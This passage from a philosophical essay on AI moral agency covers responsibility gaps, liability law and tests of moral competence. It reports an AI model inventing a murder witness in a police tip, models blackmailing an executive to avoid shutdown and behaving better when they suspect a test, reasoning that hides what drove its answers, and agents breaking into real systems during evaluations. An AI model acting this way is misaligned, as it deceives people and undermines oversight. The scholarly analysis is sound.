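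Llorca Albareda also argues that AI gives people new things to be responsible for, such as choosing the training data and the criteria for a good answer during training. This point is useful whether or not the rest of the argument succeeds. If a hiring program learns to reject women because its developers trained it on a company's past decisions, somebody chose those records, but nobody can ask that person about the choice unless the company wrote down who made it.

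### Who could have prevented the false tip

The Philadelphia case is a good test of these theories because enough is known about it to ask what each party controlled and could have known. Anthropic developed the model, designed the test and ran it. Different companies often fill these roles, and the roles involved different decisions even though Anthropic filled them all.

The developers of Claude Haiku 4.5 had some control over its general tendencies. They could have known that a language model asked for an example will readily invent one, including an eyewitness if the example needs one, but they could hardly have known that it would do so on a page about a murder. Users often want invented examples, so this tendency is not a fault in itself. Nothing public so far suggests that the developers were seriously careless in training the model.

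The evaluators who designed the test had the most control. They decided what the model would do on live websites, and their list of prohibitions is the best evidence of what they could have foreseen. The list ruled out destructive submissions, so somebody had considered that the model might submit something harmful. They didn't have to foresee a murder tip in particular, only to realise that public websites are full of forms and that people read what is submitted. On the public evidence, the evaluators had enough control and knowledge to be blamed for carelessness, though not for deceiving the police.

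The deployer is whoever puts a system to work, in this case Anthropic, which let the test run on live websites. It controlled the model's access to the internet and decided how closely to monitor the model. Twelve days after the tip, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Those were different tests, and the disclosure came too late to prevent the tip. But from then on, at the latest, Anthropic had a strong reason to check what its models had been doing on the internet in other tests. Such a search takes time, but it is easier to criticise Anthropic for the delay in finding the tip than to show that it should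 have predicted it.

The model determined what the message said and, in List's sense, could have left the form blank. It also had access to the page. Whether it knew what it was doing is a difficult problem, but the police and the victim's family did not need to solve it to find somebody who could answer them. The model cannot compensate anyone or change how Anthropic runs its tests.

There was therefore no complete responsibility gap. The Cambridge chapter's test works well here, because people took a foreseeable kind of risk and could easily have reduced it. Kiener's theory also works well. His dilemma barely arises, because the company can answer for all its staff and the police could send all their questions to one place. Deciding who should answer would have been harder if one firm had made the model, another had written the test and a third had run it.

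A partial gap in responsibility may remain. Suppose detectives had believed the tip, arrested an innocent man and held him overnight. If a neighbour had invented the sighting, he would deserve serious blame for lying to the police about a murder. The evaluators would deserve less blame, for carelessness, even though the harm to the man was the same. Whether this difference leaves a gap depends on what the model did. If it was only filling in a form with sample text, nobody lied, and carelessness is all there is to blame. If the model did lie but is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame, nobody can fully answer for the lie.

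### Making somebody pay

A court could compensate the man without deciding any of this. There are three main legal rules for making a company pay. Under fault liability, the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for a certain kind of harm however careful it was. Under product liability, the manufacturer pays if a defect in its product caused the harm. The victim usually has to prove the defect but not carelessness.

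The rules give companies different reasons to be careful. Suppose a company is about to sell a batch of AI controllers for home heating. Without safeguards, there is a 10% chance that one will start a fire, which would do €100,000 of damage. Fitting a standard cut-off switch to the whole batch costs €3,000 and reduces the chance to 4%. The engineers have thought of a new software check that would cost another €1,000 and reduce the chance to 2%, but nobody outside the company knows about it.

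| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Expected damage | Company's expected cost: fault | Strict | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Switch | €3,000 | €4,000 | €3,000 | €7,000 | €6,000 |
| Switch and software check | €4,000 | €2,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 | €5,500 |

Expected damage is the chance of a fire multiplied by the damage it would do. The last three columns show the cost of the safeguards plus the compensation the company can expect to pay. Under fault liability, a court would expect a careful company to fit the switch, so the company pays for a fire only if it left the switch out. The product liability figures are based on the assumption that courts would find a defect in any controller without a switch, and would trace three quarters of the fires that happen with a switch fitted to a defect. The other quarter might come from misuse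 that the company had clearly warned against.

Without liability, the company would save money by adding no safeguards. Fault liability gives it a reason to fit the switch but not to add the software check, since no court would criticise it for leaving out a safeguard nobody else has heard of. Under strict or product liability, the check saves the company more in compensation than it costs. Adding the check is also the best choice overall, because it reduces the combined cost of safeguards and damage from €7,000 to €6,000.

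If courts knew about the check and required it, fault liability would work just as well. Courts have had a century to learn what a careful driver does, but they know much less about what a careful AI developer does. This is an argument for strict or product liability while the technology is new.

These rules also determine who bears the remaining risk. If the company fits only the switch, the homeowners bear €4,000 of expected damage under fault liability, while the company bears it under strict liability.

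Strict liability works less well when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. If the company owns only €30,000, it cannot pay more than that. Adding nothing then costs it €3,000 on average (10% of €30,000), while fitting the switch costs €4,200. Its cheapest option is to add nothing and go bankrupt if there is a fire. Compulsory insurance can help if insurers charge careful companies less.

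None of these calculations depends on whether the controller has intentions or feelings. They also address part of Matthias's argument, since he treated moral responsibility and legal liability together. Blaming a careful company for a fire it could not have predicted would be unjust, but making the company pay is easier to defend. It profits from selling the controllers and can include the cost in the price, while the homeowner whose kitchen burns down cannot pass on the loss.

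### Machines as legal persons

A legal person is anything that can hold its own legal rights and duties, so it can own property and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and some people have proposed that robots should be too.

The best-known proposal is in the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several solutions, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with this status would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament stated in another resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

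The one real advantage of electronic personhood is that a victim could sue the robot and collect from its fund without finding out which of twenty companies was at fault, which would avoid Kiener's dilemma. But someone would have to finance the fund, and if the makers put in €30,000 and owed nothing more, they would be in the same position as the company that does best by taking no care. Insurance can provide the same advantage without this risk, because no one has to pretend that the robot is paying.

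Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. In 2022 Idaho passed a law that bars granting personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI systems as legal persons. The ban also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather.

These laws do not settle whether an AI system could be a moral agent, or whether anyone could wrong it. Most people think dogs can be wronged, yet Idaho denies them personhood. The law everywhere treats babies as persons, although nobody thinks they can be blamed. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have gone further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, which is an odd thing to decide by a vote. The declaration was also unnecessary, because the bill's rules on who pays for harm would work equally well if AI systems were sentient.

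### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union has revised its product liability rules with AI in mind. Directive 2024/2853 expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It replaces a 1985 directive under which people disputed whether software was a product. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

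Several of its provisions deal with problems that Matthias described. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably appeared only after it supplied the product, but not if the defect comes from software or updates that it still controls. If the technology is so complex that a defect is excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

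Manufacturers can avoid liability under the directive by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. So where a harm was unforeseeable, the victim may get nothing. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If a false tip like the one in Philadelphia led to an arrest in Paris, the innocent man would have to rely on French law, not the directive, to claim for his lost reputation or a night in a cell. The Commission had proposed separate rules to help victims of AI prove fault, but it withdrew them in 2025.

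California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone sued for harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault, so the law does not create strict liability. A careful developer can still win, but it has to show what it did and what it could have known, which also matter for blame.

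Foreseeability is also central to a case that California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. At the start of December, the case was less than three weeks old. Whatever the courts decide about the July attack, companies will find it harder to call the next such incident unforeseeable, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have told the public that such incidents can happen.

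## How one could tell whether an AI system acts for moral reasons

Véliz and Semler both require a moral agent to act for moral reasons. To judge whether a machine does so, Semler would look for the right beliefs, desires and abilities. Véliz would also need evidence that the machine can feel, which good conduct alone would not provide. Even on Semler's view, it is hard to tell whether a machine acts for moral reasons, because it can do what a moral reason recommends without acting for that reason.

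### Two honest shopkeepers

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. A second shopkeeper might charge the same prices because he thinks it would be wrong to cheat a child. Both act in accordance with a moral reason, but only the second acts for that reason, and a child who bought from both would be treated the same way.

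The difference might show when a tourist comes in who doesn't know the local prices and is leaving town that night. The first shopkeeper no longer has a reason to charge her fairly, while the second still does. To find out why people do something, one can change the situation so that their possible reasons would lead to different actions, then see what they do. The method can fail, though, because the first shopkeeper may still charge the tourist fairly out of habit, or because he suspects that she is an inspector.

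Language models have something like the first shopkeeper's interest in his reputation. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that such training has made models tend to give pleasing answers over true ones, which researchers call sycophancy. A model that gives kind advice may therefore be giving whatever answer gets good ratings. But the ratings explain only how the model came to give such advice. A girl whose parents praised her for sharing her toys may grow up to share things for other people's sake.

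### Other minds

Nobody can observe another person's reasons directly. The problem of other minds is the philosophical question of how anyone can know what goes on in another mind, or even that there is one. In daily life, people rely both on how others behave and on how similar others are to them. When a man blushes and apologises, his friend assumes that he is ashamed, because she would be ashamed in his place and they are the same kind of creature.

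A machine is less like us than another person is, so we have to rely more on its behaviour. But a language model's behaviour is worse evidence than a person's. Descartes thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains, this use of words is no longer a reliable sign of thought, because language models can do it.

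Evidence supports a conclusion only if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. If someone who had grown up alone on an island and never heard of remorse described it accurately, that would be strong evidence that he had felt it. The same description from a language model is much weaker evidence. Its training text includes confessions, sermons and advice columns, so it would probably produce the description whether or not it had anything like remorse.

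Gudmunsen uses the problem of other minds to argue that a moral agent need not be conscious, since people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Critics can reply that people do know that other people are conscious, or that a concept may have conditions that are hard to check. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. But then the argument works only if people are good at telling which non-humans are moral agents. A court in Falaise got this wrong when it hanged a sow, and philosophers still disagree about whether dogs and companies are moral agents.

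### The original moral Turing test

Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test in 2000, hoping to avoid disagreements about what morality requires. In the first version, based on conversations about morality, a machine counts as a moral agent if judges cannot tell it from a human "at above chance accuracy", according to the definition Stahl quotes in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*. A machine that the judges identify in 52 conversations out of 100 passes, because people tossing coins would often do as well, but one they identify in 70 fails.

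In a second version, judges read pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a human and one by a machine, without details that would reveal which is which. In the comparative form of the test, the machine passes if the judges do not consider its conduct worse than the human's.

The moral Turing test still has supporters. Aijaz (2024) writes in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* that a system that passes "may be truly considered a moral agent", and Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. But a swindler who knows exactly why people despise what he does could easily pass the first version. Thomas and Hussain (2023) similarly argue in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that someone may be very good at saying it is right to help people and yet never help anyone.

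Thomas and Hussain think the second version has the same fault, because the judges see only descriptions of actions. That seems too strict, since an accurate description is good evidence of what a machine did. But it is poor evidence of why the machine did it, and both of Kant's shopkeepers would pass the test. Judges may also respond to style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* offers this as the explanation for GPT-4's high ratings in the modified test by Aharoni and colleagues. In *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, Antipov (2025) proposes more modestly that such a test can help to show that a system is ethically safe, though not that it is a moral agent in the human sense.

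Stahl doubted in 2004 that computers could pass a moral Turing test, because they did not grasp the meaning of the data they processed. To act well, people must pick out which of a situation's countless aspects matter, and Stahl thought this required a body and a life in the world. He underestimated how well machines would learn to talk, but researchers now test for the skill he described.

### A roadmap for testing moral competence

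In 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating the moral competence of language models. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers for the reasons that make them appropriate. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, interviewed co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, about the tests the roadmap recommends.

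Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model seems to reason about a dilemma but is only reproducing something from its training text, which includes the standard moral tests and many discussions of the answers. They therefore recommend testing models on new cases, including some that may prompt a model to give the answer people seem to want. One case involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

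Models can also be brittle, meaning that a small change in the form of a question changes the answer. In one study, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Testers should therefore ask each question in several ways.

The test should also vary the facts of the case. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added to the case, but not when the day is. This repeats the test of the shopkeepers and directly tests reasons-responsiveness.

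The last obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without holding any of them. The roadmap proposes separate evaluations for different cultures, which would help more with the differences in norms than with telling whether a model holds the views it expresses. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

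### Rewording the question

Some models give different moral advice when the wording of a question changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), gave moral dilemmas to several models and, in one of their studies, to 474 people. Unlike the people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no". A model with this bias might answer "no" both when a woman asks whether to report a colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet, and so give her opposite advice. The reasons for and against reporting him don't determine such answers.

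*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more favourable results from a test in which eight models had to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Irrelevant changes significantly affected how many features the models listed, but had little effect on the overall content of the lists. For example, a model might list a neighbour's age and frailty as two features in one answer and combine them into one in another. These results are compatible with those of Cheung and her colleagues, because a model may notice the same features each time and still reach opposite verdicts.

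Low scores can be as misleading as high ones. RIET Lab tested how well twelve leading models could apply a given moral principle to a situation. Follow-up experiments suggested that a large share of the low scores came from the required format and the task's framing rather than from an inability to apply the principle.

Other researchers test for consistency, which requires no list of correct answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's rankings are transitive. A model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, for example, should also rank honesty above obedience. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes measuring the structure of a model's judgements instead of comparing them with human ones. Consistency may be necessary for moral competence, but it is not enough, because a swindler can consistently rank money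 above loyalty and loyalty above honesty.

### New cases

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that most evaluations check whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios, in which someone has already decided what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored models on five abilities: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. They compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on existing scenarios, but several did significantly worse than them on new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details.

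An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to teach a model to apply a moral theory to new cases. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on a different theory. In utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most good. In deontology it is the one that duty requires, and in virtue ethics it is what a person of good character would do. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, generated the dataset's answers for each theory. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. The dataset's utilitarian answer is to kill him, while its answer under the other two theories is to spare him.

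Each copy practised on 119 dilemmas. It gained 3 points for choosing what its theory recommended, lost 1 for choosing the other option and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also gained 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2. The right choice without any of these words therefore earned 3 points, while the wrong choice with plenty of them earned only 1. An and Du then tested the copies on 50 dilemmas that had not been part of the training:

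| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du rescaled the results so that the three theories' scores add up to 1. This makes the gaps between the scores larger and means that they are not percentages of correct choices. An and Du also report each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look a little better. The deontological copy did best halfway through training and then got worse. The virtue ethics copy never improved.

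Even so, the utilitarian copy clearly learned something that it could apply to new dilemmas. It may have learned to choose whatever does the most good, or a simpler rule that usually gives the same answer in this dataset, such as choosing the more drastic option. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, so they may not show which it learned. A better test would include dilemmas in which the drastic option does less good. The copy's written reasoning is little help in telling the two apart, because the copy earned points for using utilitarian vocabulary.

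### Explanations and conduct

Some tests also examine the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025), for example, evaluates how models reach their moral decisions as well as what they decide. This tells us about a model's reasons only if the written reasoning led to the decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hints had changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases. A model's good moral explanation may therefore have had little to do with its decision. People also give sincere explanations that leave out what moved them.

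There is less evidence about whether models do what they say is right. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway.

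The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these figures are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. But they show that a model can make a correct moral judgement and still act badly. This doesn't prove that the models were wholly unresponsive to moral reasons, because people also often do things they believe to be wrong. Recent models often notice when they are being tested, which weakens behavioural evidence because a model may behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test.

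### The hard problem of moral normativity

An AI system could treat morality the way a spy treats the customs of a foreign court. The spy may learn them so well that he always bows at the right moment and notices when others do not. But he still thinks the customs have no authority over him, and he will drop them when his mission ends.

In *AI Agents and the Hard Problem of Moral Normativity*, Luise Müller is concerned with AI agents that pretend to share people's values while secretly pursuing other aims. Such agents may be morally competent, since they know what good behaviour looks like, but Müller calls their competence "fickle with respect to the normativity of ethical standards". A standard's normativity is what makes it something one ought to follow, not just a description of what people do.

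A system might be unbound by moral standards in either of two senses. It might not treat them as binding, just as the spy does not treat the customs of the court that way, or the standards might not apply to it at all. A swindler is unbound only in the first sense. He doesn't care that stealing is wrong, but most people think he still ought not to steal.

Whether a system treats moral standards as binding is a question about its motives, which researchers can investigate by checking whether it follows the standards when it gains nothing by doing so. Secret disobedience is evidence that it does not treat them as binding. But it is no evidence about whether the standards apply to the system, because they apply to swindlers, who also disobey in secret. Whether they apply depends on whether the system is the kind of thing that can do wrong. This second question is the one that resembles Chalmers's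 hard problem, because researchers could explain every mechanism behind the system's behaviour and still not know the answer.

Müller suggests that safety requires "normatively constituted" AI agents. Presumably, following moral standards would be part of what made such a system an agent, rather than a rule someone added later. It is hard to say how anyone would build one, or distinguish it from a system that behaved morally for a long time while hiding other aims.

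### Looking inside

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help show whether an AI system acts for moral reasons. Kant's shopkeepers differ in what goes on inside them, and researchers can examine and alter a model's internals far more freely than a shopkeeper's brain.

The anthropomorphism survey describes an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation changed the model's behaviour. Suppose researchers could do the same with a model that refuses to help a man read his wife's private messages. They might find one internal state that tracks whether an action would harm someone and another that tracks whether the user will be pleased. If weakening the first made the model agree to help, and weakening the second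 made no difference, this would be good evidence that the model refused because of the harm to the wife. They could also weaken any state that tracks whether someone is observing, which would be like convincing the first shopkeeper that the tourist is not an inspector.

Finding such a state isn't enough, because a model may contain information it never uses. According to the survey, models can also have similar internal patterns without being sensitive to the same features of their input. A state that seems to track harm might really track words such as "hurt" and "victim", in which case the model would overlook a cruel plan in a politely worded memo. Researchers can check for this by giving the model such a memo.

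Suppose that a model passes every test. It gives sensible judgments on new cases, ignores irrelevant details such as the day of the week, and behaves the same when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. Researchers also trace its refusals to an internal state that tracks harm to others. Semler could accept that the model acts for moral reasons. Véliz could reply that the researchers had only found a sophisticated instruction, because a model that feels nothing cannot value anything. They could agree about every measurement and still disagree about what it takes to treat something as a reason. More experiments of this kind would not settle that disagreement or show whether the model deserved praise for refusing.

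Certainty about an AI system's motives is too much to ask. Kant thought that people can never be sure, even about themselves, that they acted from duty and not from hidden self-interest. They still learn to tell honest shopkeepers from calculating ones, mostly by watching for years what each does when honesty would lose them money. A language model may be in use for only a year or two, but in that time it interacts with far more people than any shopkeeper. Records of those interactions, shared with users' consent, may be better evidence than a test, because ordinary use gives fewer signs that anyone is checking the model's behavior.

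## Whether the easy problems can be settled first

Véliz and Semler disagree about what it takes to act for moral reasons, and if courts had to wait for them to agree, the victims of AI systems might never get a ruling. Behdadi and Munthe would avoid this delay by dropping the term "moral agent" from practical discussions. That works for a practical question only if its answer doesn't depend on who is right about moral agency.

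The table applies this test to five questions.

| Question | If AI systems cannot be moral agents | If they can | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the harm? | The company that makes or uses the system, or its insurer | The same | No |
| Whom should people blame? | Anyone who was careless or worse | The same people, and perhaps the system too | Only as regards the system |
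| May people punish the system, or only correct it? | Only correct it | Perhaps punish it as well | Yes, for punishment |
| May the system make high-stakes decisions alone? | Not if somebody ought to answer for the decision itself | Perhaps, if it is reliable | Yes, for some decisions |
| Should companies try to build moral agents? | Only in the engineer's sense | It depends partly on whether people could wrong them | Yes, for full moral agents |

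### Paying, blaming and punishing

When a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, her employer usually has to pay, even though she is clearly a moral agent. Finding out that an AI system was a moral agent would therefore not necessarily change who pays. Lawyers call the employer's duty vicarious liability, and an anonymous reviewer of List's paper suggested extending it to AI. Courts judge negligence by an objective standard of reasonable conduct. They could apply a similar standard to an AI system working for a company, and make the company pay, without deciding whether the system could understand moral reasons.

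Legal personhood doesn't depend on moral agency either. A university can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it educate people, not because the university matters in itself. List calls such rights "derivative", and would give them to AI systems only if this served the interests of beings that matter in themselves. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* similarly treats what robots are and which legal status would be useful as separate questions.

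The blame people deserve depends on what they did and what they could have known. List thinks people can be responsible for what a system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. An engineer who skips a safety test is careless whether or not the system she is building is a moral agent.

Whether anyone should blame the system as well is a difficult problem. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte adopt a theory that explains "quality of will" in terms of desires, and argue that some AI systems can show their quality of will in what they do. If so, a bad act could reflect badly on the system itself. Keshet would reply that a language model has no will to show. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges add that blaming AI systems can serve many of the same purposes as blaming people. This is a reason to blame them but, like the Extension Argument, it leaves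 open whether they deserve blame.

Whether a system can be punished also depends on what it is like. Himma and Sparrow think punishment makes sense only for a being that can suffer. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, suggest that people could refuse to cooperate with a fully responsible machine or deny it what it wants. A system with desires but no feelings might be punishable in these ways.

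Engineers retrain faulty AI systems every day, but they can treat this correction as purely technical only if the system is not a moral patient. If a system had feelings, retraining might wrong it, much as a surgeon would wrong someone by altering his character without his consent.

### A decision that nobody makes

Semler argues that people should not hand some decisions over to current AI systems, even if the systems always get them right. In Semler's example, an executive named Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees. There is a right choice, but it is hard to find, and company policy lets her delegate the decision. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. The coin is unreliable, but the assistant manager and the AI system would both choose correctly and could give good reasons.

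Semler thinks Camilla still does wrong if she uses the AI system. On Semler's account, existing AI systems have no mental states, so they do not act and cannot wrong anyone. A man can demand an apology from an angry passer-by who pushes him over, but not from the wind if it blows him over. Suppose Camilla's company dismisses Fabiana, who thinks the choice was a mistake. If the assistant manager made the choice, she can accuse him of treating her unfairly. If the AI system made it, she can complain only that Camilla left it to a machine, which is not what she is upset about.

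Semler argues that Fabiana isn't necessarily better off if nobody has wronged her, because her right to a fair decision means little when nobody is in a position to respect or violate it. Similarly, people could avoid ever breaking a promise by never making one, but their friends would lose something valuable.

Camilla is more responsible than the argument implies. Semler uses "delegating" to mean that Camilla commits herself to acting on the result. If she then signs the letter, she has dismissed Fabiana, who can accuse her of doing so without checking the reasons. The argument is stronger when nobody adopts the result, for example when a delivery company's software closes a driver's account automatically.

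Having a person examine each decision and make it her own would address much of Semler's concern. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly recommends that public offices fit AI systems into complete networks of human moral agency. Its argument relies partly on the fact that people can upgrade a digital system or simply instruct it to change its characteristics. It doesn't rely on consciousness, which the paper suggests philosophers may have discussed too much.

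When a self-driving car has half a second to make a decision, no one has time to review it first. Passengers and pedestrians mostly want the car to brake reliably, and tests can show whether it does. So the case in this row of the table depends on moral agency only where people are owed more than a correct result.

### Licensing a system for high-stakes decisions

List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. This would stop companies from escaping liability by saying "the algorithm did it". The proposal doesn't cover robotic floor cleaners or automated trains in tunnels, because their limited abilities or surroundings create no new kind of risk.

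Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to adjust patients' painkillers overnight without asking a doctor. A regulator could apply the proposal as follows:

1. *Classify the use.* An overdose can kill, and no person checks each dose, so the stakes are high.
2. *Test the system against List's conditions for responsibility.* Testers could see whether it responds properly when a patient refuses a drug. They would also check that it has access to records of allergies and earlier doses, and that it can withhold a dose or call a nurse.
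3. *Name a legal representative.* The hospital or the manufacturer accepts liability for whatever the system does, and proves that it has enough money or insurance.
4. *Require a recorder.* Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box", which would continuously store sensor readings and information about the system's internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

The second step is the hardest. List's conditions concern what a system can do, so the regulator would not need to know whether it feels anything. But Véliz would say that a system could pass all the tests without being a moral agent, so a regulator who licensed it on the tests alone would be siding with List. The third step allows the regulator to stay neutral. List allows either route or both. A cautious regulator would always insist on a legal representative and treat the tests as evidence of safety.

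The third step has a limit, though, because a representative can take over liability but not guilt. List says that even with compensation, society must still decide whether systems without "at least a modicum of moral agency" should ever make such decisions.

### Whether companies should build moral agents

List wants engineers to try to build moral agents for high-stakes work, but others think they should not. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

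Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mainly argue that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. Engineers can prevent harm with safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on someone, or by limiting where people use a machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that calling a machine "moral" suggests that it cares about people, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them.

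Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. But they describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

- Doing nothing would allow harm. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- The safety of different people conflicts, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for all the patients who need it.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine that would help him.

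They think the machine has to make a moral judgement in such a case if asking a person is impossible or too slow.

Robbins has suggested "enveloping" machines instead. A dishwasher works inside a box, so it never hits anyone. Self-driving cars could likewise have zones without pedestrians or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that people everywhere else would then be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous.

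Another weakness of the comparison with a therapy dog is that the dog doesn't take over the nurse's job, as a machine might. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Fabio Fossa argues that whether a machine gets a moral role depends on the task. If people need moral judgement to do a job, automating the whole job gives the machine a moral role, even if nobody intended it.

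The false tip in Philadelphia gives some support to both sides. No list of prohibitions can cover everything, and a model that reliably recognised that it is wrong to invent a witness to a murder would have left the form blank. But keeping the model off live websites would also have prevented the tip and been easier to check. Restricting a system seems better than building moral reasoning into it, unless the restrictions would stop it from doing its job.

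This part of the dispute does not depend on any theory of moral agency, because Formosa and Ryan mainly defend machines that apply moral principles without being conscious. Müller notes that questions about responsibility and rights do not arise for "artificial moral agents" in this undemanding sense. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who also contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, welcome this because they want the people who design and build the machines to bear the blame.

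The choice is harder if companies try to build full moral agents. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) argues that systems that follow moral rules without human-like understanding may apply them in terrible ways. A system that treated all severe distress as bad might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to her room. A more human-like moral psychology might help, but Arvan thinks a system with one would probably repeat human moral failings. It would also plausibly be conscious and deserve rights, so people could no longer control it however they liked.

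Formosa and Ryan do not think this is a reason against building such systems. They point out that babies can suffer too, which gives parents a reason to treat their children well rather than a reason to have none. But parents don't usually have children to sell their labour. A company may plan on the system working without pay, and that plan fails if the system is entitled to refuse.

### Agents that nobody can wrong

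Arvan's systems would be both moral agents and moral patients. Formosa and colleagues argue that a machine might be only the first:

1. A being is a moral patient only if it can consciously register that something has promoted or frustrated its interests.
2. A system without consciousness might weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new situations, well enough to count as a limited moral agent.
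3. Such a system would be a moral agent but not a moral patient.

Step 1 doesn't require feelings. A "philosophical Vulcan", for whom nothing feels good or bad, could still be consciously aware that its plans had failed. Floridi and Sanders dismissed the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient as "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect such an agent. But a thing can be affected without being wronged. For example, a careless driver who dents a car doesn't wrong the car.

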